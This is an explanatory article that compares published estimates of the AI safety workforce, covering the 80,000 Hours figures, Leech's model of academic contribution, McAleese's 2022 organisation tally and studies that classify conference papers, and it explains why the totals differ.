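# How many people work on AI safety: the published estimates and what they count

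## What a count of AI safety workers measures

AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It includes research on how AI models behave and how people can keep control of them, as well as policy work in governments, think tanks and AI companies. The field is small and recent. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked on AI safety full time, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and recommends AI safety as a career. The field has no professional register or standard job title, so people can only estimate its current size.

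Three estimates published within about three years differ widely. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (Hilton, 2022) put the total at about 400 people. A 2025 tally of organisations came to 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* then treated that tally as a probable undercount and gave "a few thousand" instead.

These figures rise sevenfold or more. The field did grow fast, but the totals also count different people. Hilton's 400 worked directly on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. The 1,100 worked at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. The few thousand work on any major risk from AI, whether or not it comes from systems that seek power.

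### Why anyone counts

The usual reason for counting AI safety workers comes from cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing social problems to find where one more worker or one more dollar would do the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calculates the good an extra person does by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. If N people already work on a problem, one more raises the effort by 1/N, so with the other two factors fixed, the value of joining is proportional to 1/N. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first and leave the harder or less useful ones to those who come later.

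A common way to estimate how much each additional worker contributes is to assume logarithmic returns. Suppose N workers together produce a benefit of k ln N, where k is a constant. The 401st worker then adds k ln(401/400), or about k/400, and the 4,001st adds about k/4,000, a tenth as much. Going from 400 workers to 800 would add as much benefit as going from 4,000 to 8,000, with a tenth as many recruits.

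Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives an argument for a curve of this shape. It assumes that a field consists of separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about the same number in each, and that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the value of solving it. If workers start with the easiest problems, each order of magnitude takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt also used a spreadsheet to test a less tidy case, with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and effort spread evenly over all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort, the marginal return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200 units, whereas the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth.

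The rule holds fairly well in the middle of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail near the beginning or the end, and a field that had a few dozen people in 2017 may still be near its beginning. Oesterheld (2020) argues more generally that people can easily measure the effort already invested, but that it is difficult to get from there to the value of the next unit, which is what they want to know. Nobody has observed the tenfold gap between the 401st worker and the 4,001st, which follows from the assumed curve.

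The count does not need to be very exact for scoring how neglected AI safety is. The 80,000 Hours rubric gives a problem 8 points for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full time, 6 points for 1,000 people and 4 for 10,000. Interpolating between these gives a score of about 6.8 for a field of 400 people, 5.9 for 1,100 and 5 for 3,000. These differences matter because two points stand for a factor of ten, but an error of a hundred people barely changes the score. Hilton spent about two days on the 2022 figure and judged that more work would not improve it enough to change anyone's decision. The rubric also has a column for annual spending, and 80,000 Hours advises using whichever column makes the problem look more crowded, so a problem with few workers can still get a low neglectedness score if spending on it is high.

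Neglectedness still strongly affects these comparisons. It spans six orders of magnitude in the 80,000 Hours rubric, while solvability spans four. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvability, which it calls tractability, varies in practice by only two or three orders of magnitude. If that is right, the number of people already working on a problem affects how it compares with others much more than any judgement of its tractability.

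People also use headcounts to criticise AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and contrasted this with the money going into more powerful systems. Because this argument concerns what companies choose to staff, it needs a different count from the career adviser's, one that excludes people such as policy researchers at universities.

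### People and full-time equivalents

Ten people who each spend half their working week on AI safety count as ten by headcount but as five full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, however many people share it. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) uses FTE to measure research capacity.

Full-time equivalents (FTE) are a better unit than headcount for judging how neglected a risk is, but they are harder to estimate accurately. Staff pages list who works at an organisation but rarely how much of their time goes to a particular risk, so the estimator has to guess that share for each organisation.

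Writers also switch between counting people and counting FTE. Hilton's summary gives "around 400 people", but the method behind it estimates FTE. The 1,100 is also a sum of FTE, while "a few thousand" refers to people. These last two figures need not conflict, since 3,300 people each giving a third of their time would make 1,100 FTE. Nobody has shown that the average share is a third, but the example shows how much of the apparent disagreement could come from the difference in units alone.

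### Kinds of work

Most estimates separate technical from non-technical work. Technical AI safety covers machine-learning, engineering and conceptual research meant to make AI systems safe. Non-technical work, or governance, covers policy, strategy, advocacy and standards. McAleese's non-technical category also includes "meta-level work", such as McAleese's own post counting AI safety researchers.

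Counts can also distinguish direct work, which is aimed at the risk itself, from complementary roles such as operations, management and grantmaking, which support the people doing direct work. Hilton thought, with a great deal of uncertainty, that complementary roles employed about twice as many people as direct ones. On that estimate, a count that includes both is about three times as large as a count of direct work alone. 80,000 Hours also treats fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field, as support, in contrast to direct roles in research and policy.

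### Five choices behind every total

Every estimator has to decide which risks count. McAleese includes only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. 80,000 Hours has published both narrow and wide figures. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control, roughly keeping AI systems to the goals people intend, at "probably around 1,000", and says that only tens of people work on many other risks. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a few thousand for the most important challenges from AI taken together. The wider list of risks must explain part of that gap, but it may not explain all of it, because several risks with tens of people each would add only a few hundred. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has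 also told a reader that misalignment alone occupies thousands of people rather than tens of thousands, which is hard to reconcile with 1,000 unless he was counting more loosely.

A count also depends on which roles it includes, and engineers are harder to classify than operations staff. Hilton counted engineers who work directly on safety research but left out those who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that serve mainly other purposes. At a company where one team trains the models and another studies them, one person's job can include both kinds of work. McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone who works on AI safety, including research engineers and analysts, so the term does little to settle such cases.

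Some safety work is part-time or goes by another name. A machine-learning professor may spend two days a week on making models robust to manipulation and never describe it as AI safety. The 2025 tally largely missed such people, which is why 80,000 Hours suspected an undercount. Hilton deliberately left out indirect work, and the problem framework gives a reason for doing so, using ageing as an example. Few scientists set out to prevent ageing, yet most of the progress probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort, then lowers the problem's solvability score because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Quoting the narrow count without that adjustment makes an extra worker look more valuable than the framework implies.

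A commenter on Hilton's post objected to the label, writing that many researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of people "directly working on x-risks". The commenter added that leaving these researchers out of the count signals to them that they do not belong, at a time when concern about these risks is spreading among AI researchers anyway. The point about belonging is tactical and doesn't affect whether 400 was accurate, but the point about indistinguishable work does. If two people write the same kind of paper and only one of them is counted, then inclusion depends on motives or affiliations, and the total is a poor guide to how much research exists.

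Whether a count includes trainees can change the total more than almost anything else. Hilton excluded people who were still building their skills, while McAleese included participants in research training programmes and some graduate students. The choice mattered less when these programmes were small. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, now estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will go through AI safety fellowships in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' fieldbuilding guide. That headcount is twice the whole 2025 tally. The fellowships would total 575 FTE if each lasted three months.

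Finally, adding up staff lists counts a researcher twice if they work at a non-profit and also appear on a university group's page. Thomas Kwa, commenting on McAleese's post, checked eight writers of that year's top posts on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for technical safety research, and found that four or five were already in the tally under an employer. Listing people by name avoids double counting but doesn't show how many hours each person works. Old records can also inflate totals. Hilton warned that the database behind part of the 2022 estimate might include people who had since left the field.

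The fieldbuilding guide reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now hold full-time AI safety roles. The same guide puts the entire field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Even allowing for some growth since then, if both figures used the same definition of an AI safety role, almost everyone in the field would have come through BlueDot. It is much more likely that the two figures use different definitions.

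### Everyone counts as one

All of these counts give each FTE the same weight, however valuable the work is. 80,000 Hours says in its problem framework that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. If a group has ten median researchers and one who achieves fifty times as much as each of them, losing that one person reduces the headcount by 9% and the output by 83%.

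McAleese offers some evidence of how uneven output is in AI safety by applying Lotka's law, an empirical rule about publishing, to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. The rule predicts that if C people publish one article, about C/Xⁿ people publish X articles. McAleese set C at 80 and found that n = 2.3 fitted best, which gives 80 authors with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. Excluding the few authors who wrote four or more, these figures imply that about 22 of 102 authors wrote 50 of 130 posts.

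In this model, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of posts, so headcount would track output well enough if newcomers were split between prolific and occasional authors in the same proportions as existing authors. A field that grows mainly by hiring juniors could double its headcount but much less than double its output. Posts are also only a rough stand-in for progress, as McAleese notes, since more posts speed up progress only where researchers can split a large problem into parts and work on them separately.

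### How estimators have gone about it

The earliest figures were quick guesses by people who knew the main organisations, or counts of names in public databases. Gavin Leech calculated the number of academics from an estimate of what proportion of computer science research bears on the risk. Organisation tallies come from listing the groups that work on AI safety, judging how many relevant staff each one has, and adding these up. Others have tried to count safety staff inside AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers but seldom publish the numbers. 80,000 Hours has combined several of these methods into single figures for people choosing a career.

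## Early guesses and databases of names, 2017 to 2022

Wiblin (2017) estimated in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, a guide for 80,000 Hours, that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. The guide elsewhere describes them as "directly working on the problem", which seems to include technical and strategic research but not publicising the cause, since Wiblin calls that an indirect contribution. Wiblin also thought that around half the staff of a research organisation did other jobs, such as accounting or event management, so 100 researchers would have had roughly another 100 support staff. The guide puts global spending on the problem at $9 million for 2017, or $90,000 for each of 100 people before paying any support staff, so a much larger workforce is unlikely.

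### Quick guesses

In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, the news site Vox gave a figure of about 50 people working full time on technical AI safety. McAleese, who collected past estimates in 2022, dates the figure to 2020, but the article's web address contains the date 21 December 2018. The later date may come from a repost. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings on effective altruism (EA), linked to the article in November 2020. EA is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many early AI safety researchers had ties to it. The two-year difference matters because, at the 28% annual growth that McAleese later estimated for technical researchers, 50 people in 2018 would have become about 80 by 2020.

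In *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the AI industry, the investors Hogarth and Benaich (2021) counted fewer than 100 researchers working on long-term AI alignment at seven leading companies and university groups. Their summary also puts the number of full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs below 50. Neither figure covers the whole field, because both exclude independent researchers and smaller groups.

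In a 2022 Twitter thread, Benjamin Todd multiplied about 10 groups by about 10 researchers each to get an estimate of 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. He was arguing against the idea that the field already had enough people, and he contrasted the 100 with more than 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities. In a later comment on McAleese's post, he described the thread as "off the top of head" and said that it missed the last year of growth. His newer figure was 300 technical researchers, which he thought more likely to be too high than too low. Growing from 30 people in 2017 to 100 in 2022 works out to about 27% a year, compared with 58% a year if the 2022 figure is 300.

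Another guess from 2022 was 100 to 200 full-time technical researchers. It comes from tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A footnote lists what went into it:

- the "fewer than 100" from 2017
- "around 50" for 2018, which matches the Vox figure
- 430 people in a survey of effective altruists who worked on AI, including governance
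- a claim that a Cambridge course on AI safety had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not do technical safety research

Two of these were guesses at least three years old, and the other two included many people who did other work. tlevin's first draft put the number at "under 1,000", but readers objected that this was far too high. McAleese's list also includes a 2022 post on the LessWrong forum that put it at about 150.

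Gavin Leech, commenting on tlevin's post, called 100 to 200 a serious undercount. Leech's own count from two years earlier had already reached 300, and Leech considered it extremely incomplete. tlevin checked some of its entries against what was known about each organisation. Leech had counted 34 people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where tlevin put the AI safety research group at four. Leech had also counted 40 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose website listed nine research staff, and 41 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which had 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants. These three entries make up 115 of Leech's 300, and tlevin's figures for them add up to 37 at most.

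Leech had reasons for the higher numbers. The Oxford figure included research scholars on a programme that Leech had expected to grow, and the Berkeley figure included PhD students. Well-connected people had also told Leech that MIRI employed many more researchers than its website showed. That is a fair objection to relying on staff pages, and another commenter agreed that MIRI might have had more than nine, though fewer than 40. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that tlevin was counting only technical researchers, whereas Leech had estimated that about half of the 300 worked on strategy and policy. Halving Leech's figure gives 150, in the middle of tlevin's range.

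Another reader asked for a current figure, and Leech guessed 600 people "working seriously on at least one alignment project". When tlevin then asked for full-time equivalents, Leech said 350, adding that this "dumb guess" should carry no authority. The two numbers are compatible if these people spent, on average, a little under 60% of their time on the work.

### Lists of names

A list of names at least lets other people check the entries. The largest from this period is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building in October 2017 to keep track of people and organisations in AI safety. Rice had no firm criteria for inclusion. People generally qualified by publicly contributing something new on AI safety, such as an academic paper, a flowchart, a Facebook post or a substantive comment on someone else's blog. Rice also added office managers at AI safety organisations. Some organisations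 worked on several global risks, or on building advanced AI, and when Rice could not tell which of their staff worked on safety, Rice listed them all. Many entries had no start or end dates, which makes it hard to remove people who have left.

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, reported a raw count of 778 people from AI Watch. Leech warned that the count included many inactive people and others who worked on existential risk in general, and that the database's last big update had been in 2018.

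The database also had gaps. In November 2022 jskatt, a commenter on McAleese's post, could not find several well-known researchers in it, including John Wentworth, Mark Xu and Quintin Pope. Four organisations also seemed to be missing: Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's dates, the first three began in 2021 or 2022, after the update that Leech mentions. Careful filtering can remove an office manager or someone who left years ago, but it cannot add researchers whom Rice never entered. Counts from an outdated database also understate growth, because the newest organisations are the most likely to be missing.

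Another way to build a list is to look at who publishes. Leech found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be working full time. An annual review of AI safety research by a writer called Larks covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. Everyone on an author list has done some safety work, but one co-authored paper is enough to get on it, and people who keep their research private never appear. This gap mattered because MIRI was doing private research at the time.

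The length of the period also affects the count. Leech's 94 authors had about a year and a half to post, while McAleese's model of Alignment Forum posts in 2022 implies about 100 authors in only six months. Part of that increase may come from changing posting habits. McAleese cites a paper which found that new Alignment Forum posts and research preprints rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, with forum posts growing much faster than preprints. Output therefore grew more than twentyfold, while even Todd's higher figure implies only a tenfold increase in people. Using the volume of writing to measure the workforce would probably have exaggerated its growth.

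Some lists record interest in AI safety more than work on it. Leech mentions an 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety with 400 members, almost all junior. At an effective altruism conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. tlevin looked at the first five alphabetically and found four undergraduates and a PhD student. McAleese also reports that 450 of about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021. This figure probably includes governance and support staff, and it excludes everyone outside the movement.

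| List | People |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum authors whom Leech knew to be full-time | 37 |
| All Alignment Forum authors, late 2018 to 2020 | 94 |
| Researchers in Larks's review of 2019 | about 110 |
| Members of the 80,000 Hours discussion group | 400 |
| Highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety, 2021 | 450 |
| All people in AI Watch | 778 |

The largest number is 21 times the smallest. Growth in the field explains almost none of this difference, since every figure except the 450 comes from Leech's 2020 essay. The 37 is best treated as a minimum for that year, because it includes only people who posted on one forum and whose working arrangements Leech knew. The 778 is much too high as a count of active researchers, but the total number of people doing relevant work could still have been higher, because AI Watch had missed so many.

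### How the same figures spread

By September 2022, McAleese could list seven earlier estimates, but not all of them were independent. The list includes both the Vox figure and tlevin's range, and tlevin had apparently used the Vox figure to arrive at that range.

The number 300 spread especially widely. In 2022, 80,000 Hours used AI Watch to estimate that about 300 people were working directly on existential risk from AI. According to its guide *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, about two-thirds of them, or 200, did technical research. Todd also estimated 300 but counted only technical researchers, so Todd's figure for that group was 50% higher. jskatt noticed that Todd's sources also included AI Watch, so the match between the two totals adds little evidence for either. McAleese also estimated about 300 technical researchers, but by going through organisations one at a time. Todd said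 the two of them were "pretty close", and this agreement is stronger evidence because McAleese used a different method.

The State of AI Report's *2022 report launch* (2022) also gives 300, but only for safety researchers at large AI labs, and compares it with "under 100" in the previous year's report. However, the earlier figure covered alignment researchers at seven organisations, some of them academic, and the 2021 report put the major labs at fewer than 50. McAleese estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only 55 technical safety researchers combined in 2022. The 300 may be an estimate of the whole field mistaken for a count of company staff, although a much broader definition of safety could also explain it.

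The 2021 figure may have changed meaning elsewhere too. McAleese's list includes a presentation that gave fewer than 100 people working full time on technical alignment in 2021, with no mention of seven organisations. If the presentation was Hogarth and Benaich's report, as seems likely, a partial count had become an estimate for the world. jskatt asked McAleese for the source of another figure, 160 "notable researchers", which was attributed to AI Watch. Nobody answered, and the post no longer contains the number.

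A later essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, takes the figure of 300 technical researchers from "a recent post" and compares it with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The essay calls the 300 plausible "if we're counting generously", which is an opinion rather than a new count.

Estimates that share sources tend to share errors. If n estimates have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Seven estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety headcounts, but the copying suggests it is well above zero.

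Familiar figures can also influence how people read new evidence. McAleese began by noting that the generally accepted order of magnitude was 100 full-time researchers. McAleese then tallied 363 but still concluded, "to be conservative", that the right order of magnitude was around 100, although 363 is closer to 1,000 than to 100 on a logarithmic scale.

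## Modelling how much academic research counts

The lists and guesses so far mostly start from people the AI safety community already knew, so they largely miss academics whose research helps with AI safety but goes by another name. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated how much these academics contribute and concluded that it was at least the same order of magnitude as the contribution of everyone working on the problem deliberately.

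### Leech's model

Leech called the deliberate work "EA safety". It included organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of it was done at universities, but Leech left the university groups out of the academic total to avoid counting them twice.

The argument for counting other academics is that research often helps with more than its stated purpose. Some work that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer. For example, a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and of little use. Some work on the safety of current systems should also help people control far more advanced ones. Leech calls this the weak form of the mid-term safety hypothesis. A very weak form also counts indirect help, such as convincing sceptical specialists that there is a problem.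 Leech's clearest example is transparency research, which tries to show what a trained system has learned. It was a core part of 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

Leech started from a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The model multiplies that number by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

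SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech put values for these four shares in a linked online model rather than in the essay, and said none of them was obvious. The following values are only illustrative. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C = 0.8, S = 0.05, CS = 0.1 and SL = 0.1. Capabilities research then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and short-term safety research contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so SR is 0.013, or 1,170 people. Only a hundredth of capabilities research is relevant, but there is so much of it that it supplies 720 of those people.

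Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at advanced AI, which reduces 1,170 to 234. The reasons for a discount included paperwork and pressure to publish quickly and to conform. Leech deliberately set the discount very high and ignored the advantages of universities, such as their larger supply of senior people who can train juniors. The model also leaves out companies and every academic field except computer science.

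The size of the field makes little difference. The example gives 1,092 relevant people with 84,000 academics and 1,339 with 103,000. The number of academics has probably risen since 2020, because *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of authors across five subfields of AI grew until it peaked in 2023. SL matters much more. Both terms contain it, so the formula equals SL × (C × CS + S), and halving SL halves the result.

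| SL | SR | People, out of 90,000 | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 585 | 117 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 1,170 | 234 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 3,510 | 702 |

Leech wanted a lower bound, and the omissions do push the estimate down. But it is a lower bound only if SL is clearly above zero. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems, the relevance of mainstream work would be close to zero and the number of academics would not matter. Leech also calls the range for the academic contribution "vast" and warns readers not to trust the model's average results.

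The formula also uses the same SL for capabilities and safety research. Capabilities work that happens to make a system more reliable may be less useful in the long term than work designed to make systems safe. If SL were 0.05 for capabilities research and stayed at 0.1 for safety research, the example would give 810 people instead of 1,170.

SR is a share of work, so the result is closer to a count of full-time equivalents than to a headcount. Hilton later adapted Leech's proportions for one part of the 80,000 Hours estimate.

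### Whether adjacent work should count

A commenter, Buck, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about how much the two groups contributed, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. In Buck's view, alignment probably needs focused attention, and researchers trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. Buck guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

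That guess implies a discount of 89%, compared with Leech's 80%. Leech counted about 300 people in EA safety at the time. If they did 70% of the valuable work, the academics did as much as another 129 such people, and reducing the 1,170 in the example to 129 takes a discount of 89%. With these numbers, Buck's and Leech's estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about SL. Another commenter, Vojta, was much less sure, and thought that not knowing about existential risk might make a researcher's work only 10% less useful, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Replacing Leech's discount with these figures in the example gives 1,053 and 23.

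Buck also questioned Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine safety-relevant contributions from academia over about two decades and named two from EA safety in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just examples that had come to mind, and that there were probably many more. Neither list was systematic, so they are weak evidence of how productive the two groups were.

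Leech agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting heads, but had used headcount because it was relatively easy. Leech asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions to alignment, and later wrote that any measure of productivity on the real problem would make the model much more useful. In the comments, Leech linked to a step towards such a measure, an overview by the AI researcher Critch that rates existing areas of AI research by how much they might help reduce existential risk. An estimator could use ratings like these to give each area its own relevance share instead of using a single SL, although the ratings are one researcher's opinions.

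Other commenters accepted that academic work makes AI safety less neglected than it seems, but questioned how much this matters. One pointed out that a huge number of academics study animals, and that some of their research bears on animal sentience or farming, yet it would be strange to say that animal welfare is not neglected. Todd argued that most problems get some help from neighbouring fields, so this help should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. Todd thought that it probably did make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to another very small field.

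Leech replied that the absolute number still matters, because people working on safety need to know whether thousands of other researchers are about to join them. Someone planning a research programme needs to know what others will do anyway, but Todd was asking how AI safety compares with other causes, which matters when choosing between them. Leech did not expect the argument to change the priority of AI safety, since the field would still be tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities.

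One commenter argued that nearly all EA safety work advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream AI research is either neutral or does the reverse. If faster progress in capabilities increases the risk, some of this research does harm as well as good, and the formula counts only the good. A larger discount would not solve this problem, which could affect the 720 people in the example who come from capabilities research. Leech said the essay had not considered the possible harms of academic work in much depth.

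### Classifying conference papers

Researchers have since tried to measure academic safety work from publications. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 at twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 keywords for AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The safety keywords ranged from specialised terms such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" to very general ones such as "testing" and "validation". In a trial, the keywords found 91% of known safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and keep only papers whose main contribution was to safety or ethics. This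 left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, used a narrower definition and no keywords. It was mainly meant to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. DeepSeek language models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, again using titles and abstracts. The study defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on the general reliability of narrower systems went into a separate category. The first pass found 3,172 possible safety papers. The second removed those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182.

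Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. The conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers overall, so the share devoted to safety rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. More than half of the increase came in the final year. Applying these shares to 90,000 academics gives 450 people in 2020 and 5,760 in 2025. This calculation is crude, because papers at leading conferences are not a representative sample of academic work and many have authors at companies, but it suggests that a relevance share chosen in 2020 would be badly out of date by 2025.

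These studies also differ from Leech's SR in scope. They count papers that are mainly about safety, whereas Leech also wanted to include research that helps safety by accident. A capabilities paper with a useful side effect would count towards SR but not towards Silva's total.

The two totals, 2,874 and 2,182, look similar, but they consist largely of different papers. Silva found 1,882 papers in both datasets that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, and checked how the first pass of the narrower method had classified them:

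| Category in Silva's first pass | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Reliability | 31% |
| Safety | 27% |
| Ethics | 10% |

Much of the difference comes from robustness, uncertainty and explainability, which Roytburg and Miller counted as safety. Work like this seems to be common in the academic literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found that the number of publications had grown since 2016 and that many dealt with safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding harmful actions. Choosing between the broad and narrow definitions requires much the same judgement as choosing SL. People who think robustness research will help with much more advanced AI have a reason to prefer the broad count.

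Even with a fixed definition, some papers are hard to classify. When Silva repeated the work with a second language model, the two models agreed on 98% of decisions in the first pass but only 85% in the second. Most papers got through the second pass, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The total of 2,182 is therefore less certain than the trend, which looks much the same with or without the second pass.

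Most of the growth has been in a few subjects. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. A commenter on Leech's essay had warned about this kind of imbalance, arguing that if a safe system needs progress in two areas, extra work in one cannot make up for neglect of the other.

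Counting conference papers probably exaggerates the imbalance, because much safety research appears elsewhere. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes researchers who publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong because peer review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A former OpenAI employee also described a review process that discouraged some researchers from starting projects they might not be allowed to publish. Neither Silva nor Roytburg and Miller counted preprints that never reached a conference.

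### From papers to full-time researchers

Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords. That is almost nine times the 1,100 FTE in the 2025 tally of organisations, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the dataset. The other 8,401 had written one each in almost six years. If each of them spent three months on that paper, they did about 2,100 person-years of work, or roughly 350 FTE over six years. The three months is an assumption, as a lead author might work on a paper for most of a year and a co-author for only a few days.

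The 1,233 repeat authors are not a good estimate of the number of dedicated safety researchers either. Roytburg and Miller combined the keywords from all of an author's papers, so a single ethics keyword in one paper made the author "mixed", and people who published more were more likely to be labelled this way. The count therefore leaves out 2,328 mixed authors with at least two papers, some of whom may work mainly on safety. The dataset also covers several years, so it includes people who published twice in 2020 and then moved to another subject.

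Counting papers instead of authors has a similar problem. The 1,282 safety papers that Silva found for 2025 represent 641 FTE if the average paper takes half a person-year, or 2,564 if it takes two. Either figure would include authors at companies as well as academics, so adding it to a tally of organisations' staff would count many people twice.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) avoids part of this overlap by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If a paper has three university authors and one company author, three quarters of it counts as academic. The total for January 2020 to March 2025 was equivalent to 438 academic papers and 255 company papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI. The academic papers made up 14% of all the generative AI research from the universities in the study. This method gives every author of a paper an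 equal share of the credit, regardless of how much time each one spent on the work.

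## The 2022 tally of organisations

It is hard to tell from a list of papers what share of their working time the authors spend on AI safety. In September 2022 McAleese counted by employer instead, listing the organisations that worked on AI safety and adding up estimates of the full-time researchers at each. Only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI counted. The tally came to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in total, which McAleese rounded to 300, 100 and 400. Rounding added 37 people to the total, more than the tally has for any one organisation, but rounding up may still be right because McAleese expected to have missed some groups.

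### Where the numbers came from

McAleese most trusted web pages on which an organisation listed all its researchers, followed by information from people who worked there, then counts of people who had written research papers and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee totals. All of these can mislead. A staff page may include people who work on something else, and a LinkedIn total includes non-researchers such as accountants. Counting authors includes collaborators who helped with one paper and misses new employees who haven't published yet.

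Even people inside the field find it difficult to count staff. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) wrote on LessWrong that many organisations don't make clear how many people they employ and on which teams. The same person doubted they could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without help.

McAleese counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), a unit that includes part-time work, but also wrote that only people who worked full time on AI safety would count. A professor who spends one day a week on AI safety would count as 0.2 FTE under the first rule but be excluded under the second. Every entry in the tables is a whole number for an organisation, a lab or a group of individuals, so most professors like this are probably missing.

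A month earlier, Thomas and Eli had published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which included their own guesses about the size of many of the same groups. Their survey took about 75 hours, and Thomas wrote most of it while on SERI MATS, a research training programme. The table below shows the 12 largest of McAleese's 22 technical rows. The other ten total 45 people.

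| Group | McAleese | Range | Thomas and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 | no figure |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 | about 20 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 20–25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | about 35 technical staff of all kinds |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | 12–15 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 | 11 |
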